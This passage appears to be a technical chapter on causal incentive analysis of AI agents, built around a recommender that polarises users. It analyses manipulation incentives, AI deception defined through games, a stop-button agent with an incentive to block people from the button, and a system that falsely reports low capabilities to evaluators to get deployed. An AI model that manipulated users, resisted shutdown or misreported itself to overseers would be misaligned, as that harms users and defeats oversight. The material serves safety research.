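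The decision context matters once the recommender can observe something. Suppose it sees each user's type. It earns 0.90 from a user whom only the polarising post would polarise, but it would earn 0.30 if that user's opinion formed as it would after the neutral post. For the other two types, the choice of post doesn't affect opinion, so the two amounts are equal. The recommender therefore has an ICI only on the opinions of the 70% of users who belong to the first type.

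The inequality in the definition has no direction, so an ICI does not always encourage the agent to change something. Suppose a regulator puts a charge of 0.40 on the polarising post. That post now earns 0.38, less than the neutral post's 0.44, so the recommender switches to the neutral post. With that post, a polarised audience would reduce the recommender's utility to 0.37. There is still an ICI on opinion, but the recommender now benefits from users staying moderate.

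Because the inequality must hold for every optimal policy, there may also be no ICI in cases that a designer would want to know about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a recommender that knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama, and can show either a matching programme or addictive content. The user watches in both cases, so a helpful policy and an addictive one are both optimal. Suppose we add a node for craving, which only addictive content produces. The addictive policy depends entirely on craving, but the helpful policy earns just as much without it. There is therefore no ICI on craving, even though training might produce the addictive policy.

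Intention is a different concept, which concerns why an agent chose a particular policy. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some alternative policy just as good. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds the reverse test, subtractive intent, which checks whether the chosen policy would do as badly as the alternative if it lost its influence over a given variable.

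The two tests give different results for the recommender. Without its effect on opinion, the polarising post earns 0.36, which is worse than the neutral post's 0.44, so the recommender has subtractive intent to influence opinion. But it fails the other test, because the neutral post would earn only 0.37 even with a guaranteed polarised audience, which is still less than the polarising post earns. Changed opinions are useful to the recommender only when combined with a post that polarised users like. Both kinds of intent have the same graphical test as the ICI, so the graph cannot be used to distinguish them.

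### Why the path test works

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to a utility through X. Opinion and clicks meet this condition, but the user's type does not, because no directed path leads to it from the post.

One half of the proof shows that without such a path there is no ICI. If no directed path runs from D to X, changing the action doesn't change X, and if none runs from X to a utility, changing X doesn't change the utility. In either case U_{X_d} equals U for every user, so the averages are equal too. This argument doesn't depend on the policy being optimal, so it also covers a badly trained agent. That makes a missing path better evidence than a missing ICI. In the craving example, the path exists and one of the two optimal policies uses it.

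The other half shows that wherever there is such a path, some choice of numbers produces an ICI. Carey lets the decision be 0 or 1, makes each variable along the path copy the one before it, and sets every other variable to 0. The utility at the end then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead behaves as though the decision had been 0, the later variables copy that 0 and the utility is 0. In the recommender's opinion path, the post would determine the opinion, the opinion would determine the click, and the fee would be zero.

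"Admits" therefore means that an ICI is possible under some functions and probabilities that fit the graph, though others may give none. Suppose moderate and polarised users both clicked on the polarising post with probability 0.78, and every other number in the original example stayed the same. Opinion would still affect clicks on the neutral post, so the graph would need all five arrows. The recommender would still show the polarising post and earn 0.78, and 80% of users would still end up polarised. But it would earn the same whatever happened to their opinions, so there would be no ICI on opinion.

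People can easily lose this distinction when they apply the test. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* considers an AI system that learns from human feedback while a helper system warns the human about misleading answers. The article concludes that the AI system still has an incentive to manipulate the human's preferences, because they still lie on a directed path from the system's behaviour to the feedback. But the graph shows only that the helper has not ruled out such an incentive. Whether the incentive exists depends on how far the system's answers can shift those preferences and how much the shift changes the feedback.

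The theorem covers a single decision, but Carey extends part of it to an agent that makes several. In Carey's example, an agent must enter the digits 9 and 9 to open a combination lock. If it enters the first digit correctly, it has an ICI on the second, because the second digit determines whether the lock opens. If it starts with an 8, the second digit can no longer open the lock, and the ICI disappears. An incentive at one decision can therefore depend on the policy at another. The path test can still rule out an ICI on X if, with all the agent's other decisions treated as chance nodes, no path from the remaining decision runs through X. In that case, no policy at the other decisions can create the ICI.

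### Influence without an instrumental incentive

The variant in which everyone clicks on the polarising post at the same rate shows that an agent can change opinions without having an ICI on them. A forum post by Armstrong and Gorman, *Counterfactual control incentives*, makes the stronger objection that removing the ICI may leave the agent behaving just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. They were responding to a proposal by Carey and colleagues to choose posts according to what users would have clicked on if their opinions had not changed.

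The example is a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive item. The player loses, attributes the loss to the item and buys one. To prevent this, the designers make the matchmaking system predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the items. This works at first. Given a choice between a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better, a player with the original ranking would buy the longsword after either match, so the system gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

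Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a mace. Watching a mace in use still makes the player overrate it, but now the player also learns how to fight with one. In the data, every player who learns to fight with a mace also has a changed ranking and buys the mace. The system has to predict what a player with mace skills and the original ranking would buy, but the data contain no such player. It may attribute the purchases to the ranking, in which case the design works, or equally well to the skills, in which case it predicts a mace sale whatever the ranking and keeps choosing the opponent with the mace. If the data do include a few players with this combination, they may be very unusual. One might be an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and the system would then base its treatment of every player on that artist.

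The recommender could go wrong in the same way. In the original example, 20% of users who see the polarising post stay moderate, so a platform that recorded opinions could learn that moderate users click on it only 30% of the time. Suppose instead that the polarising post polarised everyone who saw it and the neutral post polarised nobody. The data would then include no users who saw the polarising post and stayed moderate, and a model that attributed the post's 90% click rate to the post alone would fit the data perfectly. The model would still predict a 90% click rate for users whose opinions had stayed moderate, so the recommender would choose the polarising post.

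Tom Everitt replied beneath the post that an agent may still affect a variable without a control incentive as a side effect, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. He defended the concept as a description of the agent's instrumental goals, since controlling a variable can be a subgoal only if the graph admits an incentive on it. To make this clearer, the 2021 paper renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive". Armstrong answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that", because the agent can learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt agreed that there might be subtleties there.

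The objection does not refute the theorem. In the mace example, the manipulation arises because the learned model makes wrong predictions about players absent from its training data, and a correct model would remove it. But a designer who redraws the diagram without a path through the ranking has no guarantee that the trained system will plan as the new diagram implies. Ensuring that it does requires data in which the ranking and the skills vary separately, or some other way of separating their effects.

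Koen Holtman defended the approach in the same discussion with an example where it reduces manipulation. A recommender offers a user five links in turn, and the user may leave at any point. The user clicks on each cat link with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda link with probability only 0.4, but if they do, they become so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Pandas would bring an average of 2 clicks and cats just under 1. A recommender that plans as if opinions stay fixed estimates only about 0.7 clicks from pandas, so it chooses cats. Holtman added that the design can't protect opinions if every available post changes them.

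Removing one path may also leave others that pass through the same variable. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Holtman describes an agent with a stop button. The agent plans in a model where pressing the button does not stop it, so it has no direct incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it. But suppose it is rewarded for making paperclips and could make more by threatening people until they help. Threats work better on people who cannot reach the button, so the agent has an indirect incentive to block access to it. For this reason, Holtman prefers to say that cutting a path "suppresses" an incentive. In the theorem's terms, the planning model still admits an ICI on access to the button, because that access lies on a path to the reward through people's willingness to comply. A designer therefore has to check every path through a sensitive variable, including those through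 people's reactions.

### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis introduces a concept that also covers side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on X, relative to some baseline policy, if every optimal policy moves X further than a chosen threshold from the value it would have had under the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the neutral post, and the distance is 1 if a user's opinion differs from what it would have been and 0 otherwise. The polarising post changes the opinions of the 70% of users whom only it would polarise, so the average distance is 0.7. It is also 0.7 in the variant with equal click rates, where there was no ICI.

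A graph admits an impact incentive on X if X and some utility are both downstream of the decision, even if they are on different paths. The utility is necessary because, if the decision affected no utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, and an optimal agent would not have to change X. Every graph that admits an ICI on a variable also admits an impact incentive on it, but with particular numbers an agent can have an ICI without an impact incentive. For example, under the charge of 0.40, the recommender has an ICI on opinion, but its best policy is the baseline, so it has no impact.

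Measuring the impact is also difficult because the distance compares the same user under two different posts. Other functions that fit the recommender's table give average distances anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Carey suggests instead comparing the overall distributions, which an experiment can measure. Here, the experiment would find 80% of users polarised after one post and 10% after the other.

The impact incentive is less sensitive than the ICI to how the modeller draws the agent. As with the actor-critic system earlier, redrawing a system that picks the action with the highest predicted reward can hide an ICI without changing the system. In Carey's version of the example, the graph admits an ICI on the future state of the world if the agent is drawn as maximising the reward, but not if it is drawn as maximising the prediction. Both diagrams admit an impact incentive.

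The distinction between the two concepts also affects the choice of remedy. If the worry is that a recommender deliberately manipulates its users, a path-specific objective removes that incentive but lets opinions change for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues designed such objectives to remove the ICI on a delicate state. This is enough only if the state is stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. If the worry is that users will become extremists because of what others post, Carey recommends an impact measure, which penalises the system when opinions move away from a baseline. This gives the system an ICI on opinion, because keeping opinions near the baseline now increases its reward.

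### What the graph cannot show

No graphical test indicates how strong an incentive is. In the original example, the recommender would lose 0.42 without its effect on opinion. If polarised users clicked on the polarising post with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, that post would still be the best choice, but the loss would be only 0.14, even though the diagram would be the same. The relative strength of the incentives may be what matters most to a company deciding which of two systems to deploy.

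It is also not established how often an ICI is present when the graph admits one. Carey suggests that a proof might resemble an existing result about d-separation, which shows that variables connected in a graph are dependent under almost all probabilities. The running example also suggests that an ICI is nearly always present in such graphs. The ICI on opinion disappeared only because moderate and polarised users clicked on the polarising post at exactly the same rate. If the rates were 0.780 and 0.781, the ICI would return, with a value of 0.0007. So even if a path nearly always comes with an incentive, the incentive may be too small to affect anything.

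The tests also depend on the modeller's choice of nodes. Holtman points out that a single arrow and a path through a node can replace each other without changing any prediction. If the modeller leaves opinion out of the recommender's diagram, the opinion path merges into D → C → U, leaving no opinion node on which to find an ICI. Armstrong and Gorman's game has a similar problem. Holtman noticed that their diagram has no direct arrow from the match to the purchase, although an opponent who stole all of a player's possessions would also force the player to buy replacements.

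Graphs are most useful when designers know which variables affect which others but not by how much. Designers with enough experimental data could calculate the effects directly and would not need the tests, while those who know too little about the causal structure could not draw the graph. Everitt and colleagues note that many of the arrows follow from the design of the agent and its objective. That is true of the arrows into the recommender's reward, but not of those between a post, an opinion and a click.

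The calculations so far have assumed that the user has fixed click rates. Carey warns that this assumption can lead the single-agent tests to allow some incentives that are impossible, because a user with goals of their own will not behave in every way the graph permits. The tests can also rule out incentives that exist, because a user who learns the recommender's policy and responds strategically creates a route of influence that the original graph does not contain.

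## When the other agents have goals and strategies of their own

The diagram needs a second optimiser to represent a user who adapts to the recommender's policy. Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) of 2003 assigns every decision node and every utility node to an agent, and each agent tries to maximise the sum of its own utilities. A decision rule gives the probability of each action at one decision for each possible observation. An agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules, and a policy profile is the set of all agents' policies.

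A profile fixes every probability in the diagram, just as a single policy did before. But an agent's best policy now depends on the other agents' policies. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent higher expected utility, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every policy is a best response to the rest. A finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if no agent forgets what it previously saw and did. It may have several, and the diagram doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

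The arrows in Koller and Milch's diagrams only have to represent probabilities correctly. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues required the arrows to be causal whatever policies the agents choose, and called the result a causal game. A structural causal game also has functions and exogenous variables, like a SCIM, so it supports counterfactuals.

### Influencing a policy without a path to the action

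Users may learn to ignore headlines that lead to empty pages, and a small invented game can represent this. The recommender decides whether to put an article or an empty page behind a headline, D. The user sees only the headline, which looks the same either way, and decides whether to click, C. The recommender's utility, U, is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, minus 0.2 if it chose an article. The user's utility, W, is 1 for reaching an article, −1 for reaching an empty page and 0 for not clicking.

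| | User clicks | User does not click |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Recommender 0.8, user 1 | Recommender −0.2, user 0 |
| Empty page | Recommender 1, user −1 | Recommender 0, user 0 |

The empty page earns the recommender 0.2 more than an article whatever the user does, so the recommender always chooses it, and the user's best response is never to click. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 0. If the recommender showed an article and the user clicked, the recommender would get 0.8 and the user 1.

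The graph has four arrows: D → U, C → U, D → W and C → W. The only directed path from the page to the recommender's utility is D → U, which carries the fee. No directed path leads from the page to the click, so the recommender has no agent-influencing path and no ICI on the click.

Yet the recommender's policy affects the user's policy. If the recommender shows articles with probability q, a click is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 to the user, who should therefore click when q is above 0.5. If users know q, a recommender with q = 0.6 gets every click and earns 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88, while one with q = 0.4 gets no clicks and loses 0.08. Users respond to q, and the page behind today's headline has no effect on today's click.

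To represent this dependence, Hammond and colleagues add the mechanism variables from the test for agency. D̃ is the recommender's decision rule, which here is its whole policy, and C̃ is the user's. Each decision rule has an incoming arrow from every mechanism that could change the agent's best response. The extended graph, called a mechanised graph, therefore contains D̃ → C̃, which creates a path from the recommender's policy to its reward through the user (D̃ → C̃ → C → U). It also contains C̃ → D̃, because under other payoffs the recommender's best policy would depend on the user's. Arrows between policies can form a cycle even though the original graph has none.

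A modeller can find these arrows without solving the game. To check whether a mechanism matters to a decision rule, the modeller draws it as an extra parent of its own variable and applies d-separation. The mechanism matters if it has an open connection to one of the agent's utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and what the agent observes. It also matters if it has an open connection to the observations, because it then affects which situations the agent will face. Koller and Milch's strategic relevance uses only the first condition, and only between decision rules.

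Suppose a preview lets the user see the page before clicking. The new information link D → C creates an agent-influencing path, D → C → U. It also makes the recommender's policy strategically irrelevant, because a user who can see the page doesn't need to know how often the recommender shows articles. The user clicks only on articles, so the recommender now influences the user through its action. It shows articles, and the players get 0.8 and 1.

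The game with the preview has another Nash equilibrium, in which the recommender always shows the empty page and the user never clicks. In this equilibrium, the user would ignore an article even if they could see it. That would be a mistake if an article appeared, but it doesn't lower the user's payoff because none ever does. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring best responses even in situations that don't arise. In a deterrence game in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, the same requirement eliminates two of three equilibria. In the remaining one, an adversary who can see whether the defender has committed to retaliate would attack only a bluffing defender.

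### Before or after the players choose their policies

In a game, someone can set the page to an article either before or after the players choose their policies. If an engineer secretly swaps in an article after both players have settled on their policies, the user still doesn't click, and the recommender gets −0.2. Hammond and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention. If a regulator instead announces beforehand that every page must contain an article, the user clicks, and the recommender gets 0.8. They call this a pre-policy intervention. A post-policy intervention replaces the function for D, while a pre-policy intervention sets D̃, so its effects also travel along the arrows between policies.

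An agent can perform a pre-policy intervention on itself by publicly committing to a policy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) analyses a game where commitment raises the first player's payoff from 2 to 3 and also benefits the other player. That game has the same graph as the hidden-page game. The recommender could commit to providing articles every time and get a utility of 0.8, but it would do better by committing to provide them just over half the time, which is enough to keep the user clicking. Its utility would then approach 0.9, while the user's would fall almost to 0.

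Whether a real recommender would find this policy depends on how it learns. In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the others' policies as given. A system retrained nightly on the previous day's clicks is roughly in that position, since it never compares how users would behave under different long-run policies. A system evaluated over months, while users learn, is closer to a player who can commit to a policy.

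Hammond and colleagues' main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2, and a job is worth 5. The firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, and loses 2 by hiring a lazy one or 1 by rejecting a hard one. Questions that sound alike have different answers:

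| What happens | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|
| We observe that the worker went to university | 3.5 or 4, depending on the equilibrium |
| Someone sends the worker to university after the firm has fixed its policy | Between −1.5 and 3.5 |
| The firm knows in advance that every worker must go | 3.5 |
| The firm knows in advance that a fair lottery decides who goes | 4.25 |

The worst case, −1.5, comes from an equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and the firm would reject any graduate. A worker forced to attend without the firm's knowledge loses 1.5 on average and gets no job. If the firm knew about the compulsion, it would treat the degree as uninformative and hire everyone.

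Hiding information has different effects in the two games. Mishra and colleagues point out that if the firm can't see the worker's education, its best policy no longer depends on the worker's policy. In the hidden-page game, the user can't see the page, but the user's best policy still depends on the recommender's because the page directly affects the user's utility. A designer who removes an information link may therefore remove the path between two agents' actions without removing the dependence between their policies.

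Interventions can also be visible to some players and not others. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, gives the example of a supply chain, where the effect of one firm's breakdown depends on which other firms know about it. Mishra and colleagues show how to break such cases into an ordered series of simple interventions, with each player choosing a policy at the point in the series that matches what they know. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who both defect serve two years each. Someone tells only Alice that they will both go free if they both cooperate. She now sees cooperation as a possible equilibrium and, if she picks between her two options at random, cooperates half the time. Bob, who doesn't know about the offer, still defects, so when Alice cooperates she serves five years and he serves none. The offer of shorter sentences therefore raises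 the expected total from 4 years to 4.5.

### Intending another agent's decision

A path or a link between policies shows what an agent can affect, but intention concerns its reasons for acting. Under the simple test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make an alternative policy just as good. This test needs refining for people with several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons alone would make her give. If someone guaranteed only the deduction, she might still prefer to give for the other two reasons.

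The full definition therefore allows several outcomes at once. It also considers each setting separately, where a setting is one complete assignment of values to the exogenous variables. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. O belongs to some set of variables Y. Each variable in Y has its own set of settings, and the set for O includes e. W denotes all these sets together.
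2. Some alternative policy π̂ satisfies E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}]. On the right, each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π, but only in its chosen settings.
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies the inequality.

The third condition excludes side effects. Alice's donation also signs her up for a newsletter, but guaranteeing her the newsletter wouldn't help make the alternative as good as donating. The condition also excludes lucky outcomes. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the recommender would have received its reward whatever it showed, so it didn't intentionally cause that viewing.

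Intention also depends on the agent's own causal model. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend that death, because in his model the uncle and the pedestrian are different people.

The same path test applies to intention and the ICI, so an agent can intend another agent's decision only if an agent-influencing path runs through that decision. The theorem covers a single decision, so applying it to a game requires holding the other agents' policies fixed.

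### False beliefs and deception

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Everitt and colleagues from the Causal Incentives Working Group combined intention with a definition of belief that refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if:

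- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
- the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
- the signaller does not believe it.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and either defends or retreats. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

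In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. The signaller earns 3 when strong and 2 when weak, an average of 2.9. If it honestly retreated when weak, the target would attack and the signaller would earn only 1, lowering its average to 2.8. If it were guaranteed not to be attacked, it would earn 3 every time by being honest. The signaller therefore bluffs to prevent the attack, and so intentionally causes the target's decision.

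When the signaller is weak, the target leaves it alone, as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. The target would attack if it had observed weakness, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so in the behavioural sense it has no belief about its own strength. This satisfies the third condition, because the signaller doesn't share the target's belief, but it departs from the ordinary use of "belief", since the signaller has observed its own type.

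The first condition means that deception requires an agent-influencing path, here from the signal through the target's decision to the signaller's utility. If the signaller gained nothing from what the target did, it could still mislead the target, but that would not be deception.

### Experiments with learning agents and language models

Sahbane and colleagues trained signallers in the war game and in a second game, with the target's policy fixed. In the second game, only the signaller can see a number (0, 1 or 2), and the target bets on what it is. The signaller usually gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. Ordinary training produced the deceptive policy in both games.

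The experimenters then tried two remedies. The first was to cut the arrow from the signal to the target's decision during training, as a path-specific objective would. This produced an honest signaller in the war game, but in the second game it left the signaller nothing to learn, because all its reward came through the target. The second remedy, shielding, starts with a policy known to be safe and replaces it only with a better one that passes a check for deception in every setting. It found the best honest policy in both games. The check was feasible because the games had few settings and one time step, but checking every setting could be intractable in more realistic environments.

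Shielding requires a model of the game, but observers of a deployed system seldom know its utility or its causal model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* therefore proposes a behavioural test for intention, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The test agrees with the full definition of intention if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and rejects the alternative policy only when the one it chooses is strictly better.

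The paper first applies the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. An agent trained with coins in many positions collected the coin and did not continue to the end, so by the test only this second agent intended to get the coin.

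The GPT-4 tests involve influence on a person. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests it had intended the user to seek help. In another test, a prompt instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

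A third test was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach them. But it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the extra sentence may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Each test was a single, unscored conversation, and every "guaranteed outcome" also changed the prompt's wording. The tests illustrate the method, but can't establish how often GPT-4 has any of these intentions.

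In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested for this gap between behaviour and cause in two families of open-weight language models, using a guessing game and simulated stock trading. Some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the mechanism that would have made it deceptive. Other interventions gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. Shkolnikov adds that even a deceptive mechanism doesn't show that the model is an agent in the deception, because the objective or strategy behind it may have come from elsewhere.

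### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies the different senses of influence to four cases from the games above.

| Case | Agent-influencing path | Influence on the other's policy | Intended decision | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the betting game, the signaller reports the number truthfully | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| In the war game, a weak signaller defends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
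| The recommender provides articles 60% of the time, and users know it | No | Yes | No | No |
| A recommender that always provided articles secretly switches to empty pages | No | Not until users notice | No | No |

The path criterion treats the first two cases alike. As Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge, a rule that removes every path through another agent prevents teaching and coordination as well as deception. The definition of deception distinguishes them, but applying it requires much more information about the agent's alternatives, the target's counterfactual behaviour and whether the proposition is true.

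In the third case, a recommender that can commit pays for articles only to keep users clicking, so in the ordinary sense it intends those clicks. The formal definition doesn't count this as intent because it holds the user's policy fixed, and if the user always clicks, the recommender already does better by serving empty pages.

The last case looks like a swindle. Users click because they falsely believe they will find an article, and until they notice, the recommender earns 1 per headline instead of 0.8. No definition in the table classifies this as deception or intended influence, because today's page cannot cause today's click. Adding time steps changes the result. If the diagram includes the articles users found last week, arrows lead from those articles to today's click and from there to the recommender's reward. If the recommender accepted the lower reward last week and supplied articles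 in order to win today's clicks, it intended those clicks, and today's empty page completes the deception.

### Agents that are wrong about each other

So far, the players have known which game they were playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) considers an AI system that misunderstands its own evaluation. Its capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and it reports them as high or low. A human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying.

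The human can see the true capability and is testing for honesty. The system thinks that the human sees only its report and that the human wants to avoid deploying anything dangerous, so it always reports low capabilities and expects to be deployed every time. In reality, the human deploys it in the 90% of cases where the report is true and rejects it in the rest. The system's expected utility is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whereas it would have been 1 if the system had been honest. This combination of policies is not a Nash equilibrium of the real game or of the game the system imagines.

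An incomplete-information MAID contains the true diagram, the diagram each agent has in mind, each agent's beliefs about what the others have in mind, and so on. Game theorists usually handle uncertainty about the game with a common prior, a probability distribution over possible games that all players share and update on their private information. An incomplete-information MAID doesn't assume one. A common prior can't work here because the system is certain of the wrong game, so the prior would have to give the real game probability zero, but the human is certain of the real game.

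Nash equilibria still exist in these models if everything is finite and no agent forgets what it knew or did, but the system could be in equilibrium while expecting random behaviour from a human it considers rational. This is because the human knows that the imagined game isn't real, so any behaviour in it counts as a best response, including deploying at random. Foxabbott and colleagues instead cut off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth. At the deepest level, an agent treats everyone else's policy as fixed and solves an ordinary single-agent problem. The agent one level up then treats that solution as fixed and responds to it, and so on until everyone in the real game has a policy.

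The system's false report still doesn't meet the definition of deception. The human sees the true capability and forms no false belief, so the system has only attempted to deceive. A modeller using only the true diagram would also struggle to explain the attempt, because honesty is the system's best response in the real game.

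## Measuring the effect carried by one set of paths

A list of agent-influencing paths shows how an agent can influence others. Path-specific effects measure how much of the agent's reward comes through those paths. The calculation holds every other agent's policy fixed, so the user again has the fixed click rates of the original recommender example.

### Computing the effect

Pearl defined the path-specific effect in the 2001 paper that contains the headache example. The idea is to change the action but let only some of the arrows carry the change. An algorithm in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) does this by working through the graph twice:

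1. Choose a baseline action, a new action, and the arrows that may carry the new action's influence.
2. Draw a value for every exogenous variable and compute all the other variables under the baseline action.
3. Keep the same draws and go through the graph again with the new action. Each variable takes recomputed inputs along the chosen arrows and baseline inputs along the others.
4. Subtract the baseline utility from the new utility, and average the difference over many draws.

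The baseline is the neutral post, and the user is again the one with a click draw of 5 whom only the polarising post would polarise. With the neutral post, the recommender's utility from this user is 0.95. To exclude the opinion path, we suppose that the polarising post acts along every arrow except D → O. The user then sees the polarising post while still moderate and doesn't click, so the utility is 0 and the effect is −0.95. To isolate the opinion path, we suppose that the polarising post acts along D → O but not along D → C or D → U. This is the nested counterfactual from the first section, with a utility of −0.05, so the effect is −1. If the polarising post acts along every arrow, the effect is +0.05.

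The procedure works by cutting arrows, and an arrow can belong to more than one path. Cutting C → U would remove the effect of the post's own appeal along with the opinion path. To remove only the opinion path, one can cut either D → O or O → C, and the answer is the same either way.

Averaging over all users gives these results:

| Paths that carry the polarising post | Expected utility | Effect relative to the neutral post |
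|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.78 | +0.34 |
| All except the opinion path | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| The opinion path alone | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| The post's own appeal alone | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| The fee alone | 0.49 | +0.05 |

The figure in the first row is the total effect. The second is the natural direct effect, where "direct" means only that the influence doesn't pass through opinion. The third is the natural indirect effect through opinion. If d is the polarising post and d̄ the neutral one, the definitions are:

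Total effect = E[U_d] − E[U_d̄]

Natural direct effect = E[U_{d, O_d̄}] − E[U_d̄]

Natural indirect effect = E[U_{d̄, O_d}] − E[U_d̄]

Natural effects differ from controlled effects, which set everyone's opinion to the same value. If every user were moderate, switching to the polarising post would change the recommender's utility by 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. If every user were polarised, the change would be 0.90 − 0.35 = +0.55. The natural direct effect weights these changes by the share of users who hold each opinion after a neutral post: 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.1 × 0.55 = −0.08. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because fixing the opinion doesn't block the post's direct influence on the click.

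In Pearl's example, a firm that wants to conceal a decision from its competitor is interested in the decision's direct effect. The indirect effect is the value of a bluff, in which the competitor reacts to a decision the firm hasn't taken.

The choice of paths can reverse the sign of the effect. The polarising post is 0.05 ahead of the neutral one if only the fee counts, but 0.08 behind if the post's own appeal counts too.

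### Why the parts do not add up

The direct and indirect effects sum to −0.15, but the total effect is +0.34. The missing 0.49 is an interaction. Each partial calculation makes only one of two changes: it shows the polarising post to a mostly moderate audience, or the neutral post to a mostly polarised one. Neither change pays without the other. Becoming polarised raises a user's click probability by 0.6 on the polarising post and lowers it by 0.1 on the neutral post, a difference of 0.7. The polarising post also polarises an extra 70% of users, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. (The neutral post's click rate is also 49%, but that is a coincidence.)

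Pearl describes an extreme case of this interaction, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment does nothing when aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, so the treatment's natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

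Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the opposite change. Here the opposite change starts from the polarising post and restores only the opinions that the neutral post would have produced. This is the comparison behind the instrumental control incentive on opinion, and its effect is −0.42. The direct effect is −0.08, so the total is −0.08 − (−0.42) = 0.34. In a linear model, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects of the same change add up to the total.

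*Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which puts the whole interaction into the indirect part. By that definition the indirect effect through opinion is +0.42, whereas by Pearl's it is −0.07. An auditor who saw only the −0.07 might conclude that the recommender did not benefit from polarised users, when over half of its reward depends on them.

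### What experiments can reveal

A platform can estimate the −0.08 from two randomised groups, even though it cannot show the same user both posts for the first time. It takes the distribution of opinions from the group that sees the neutral post, and the click rate for each opinion from the group that sees the polarising post. Combining them gives the 0.36 in the table, from which the platform subtracts the neutral post's 0.44.

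This works only if no hidden factor affects both opinions and clicks. In the running example, all the users who stay moderate after the polarising post belong to the 20% who never become polarised. The calculation applies their click rate of 0.3 to the 70% whom the post would have polarised. If some unmeasured trait makes people both easier to polarise and quicker to click, that 70% might have clicked at any rate. Allowing for this, and for similar uncertainty about the 10% who are always polarised, the data are compatible with any effect from −0.36 to +0.42. The usual remedy is to measure the trait and do the calculation separately for each kind of user.

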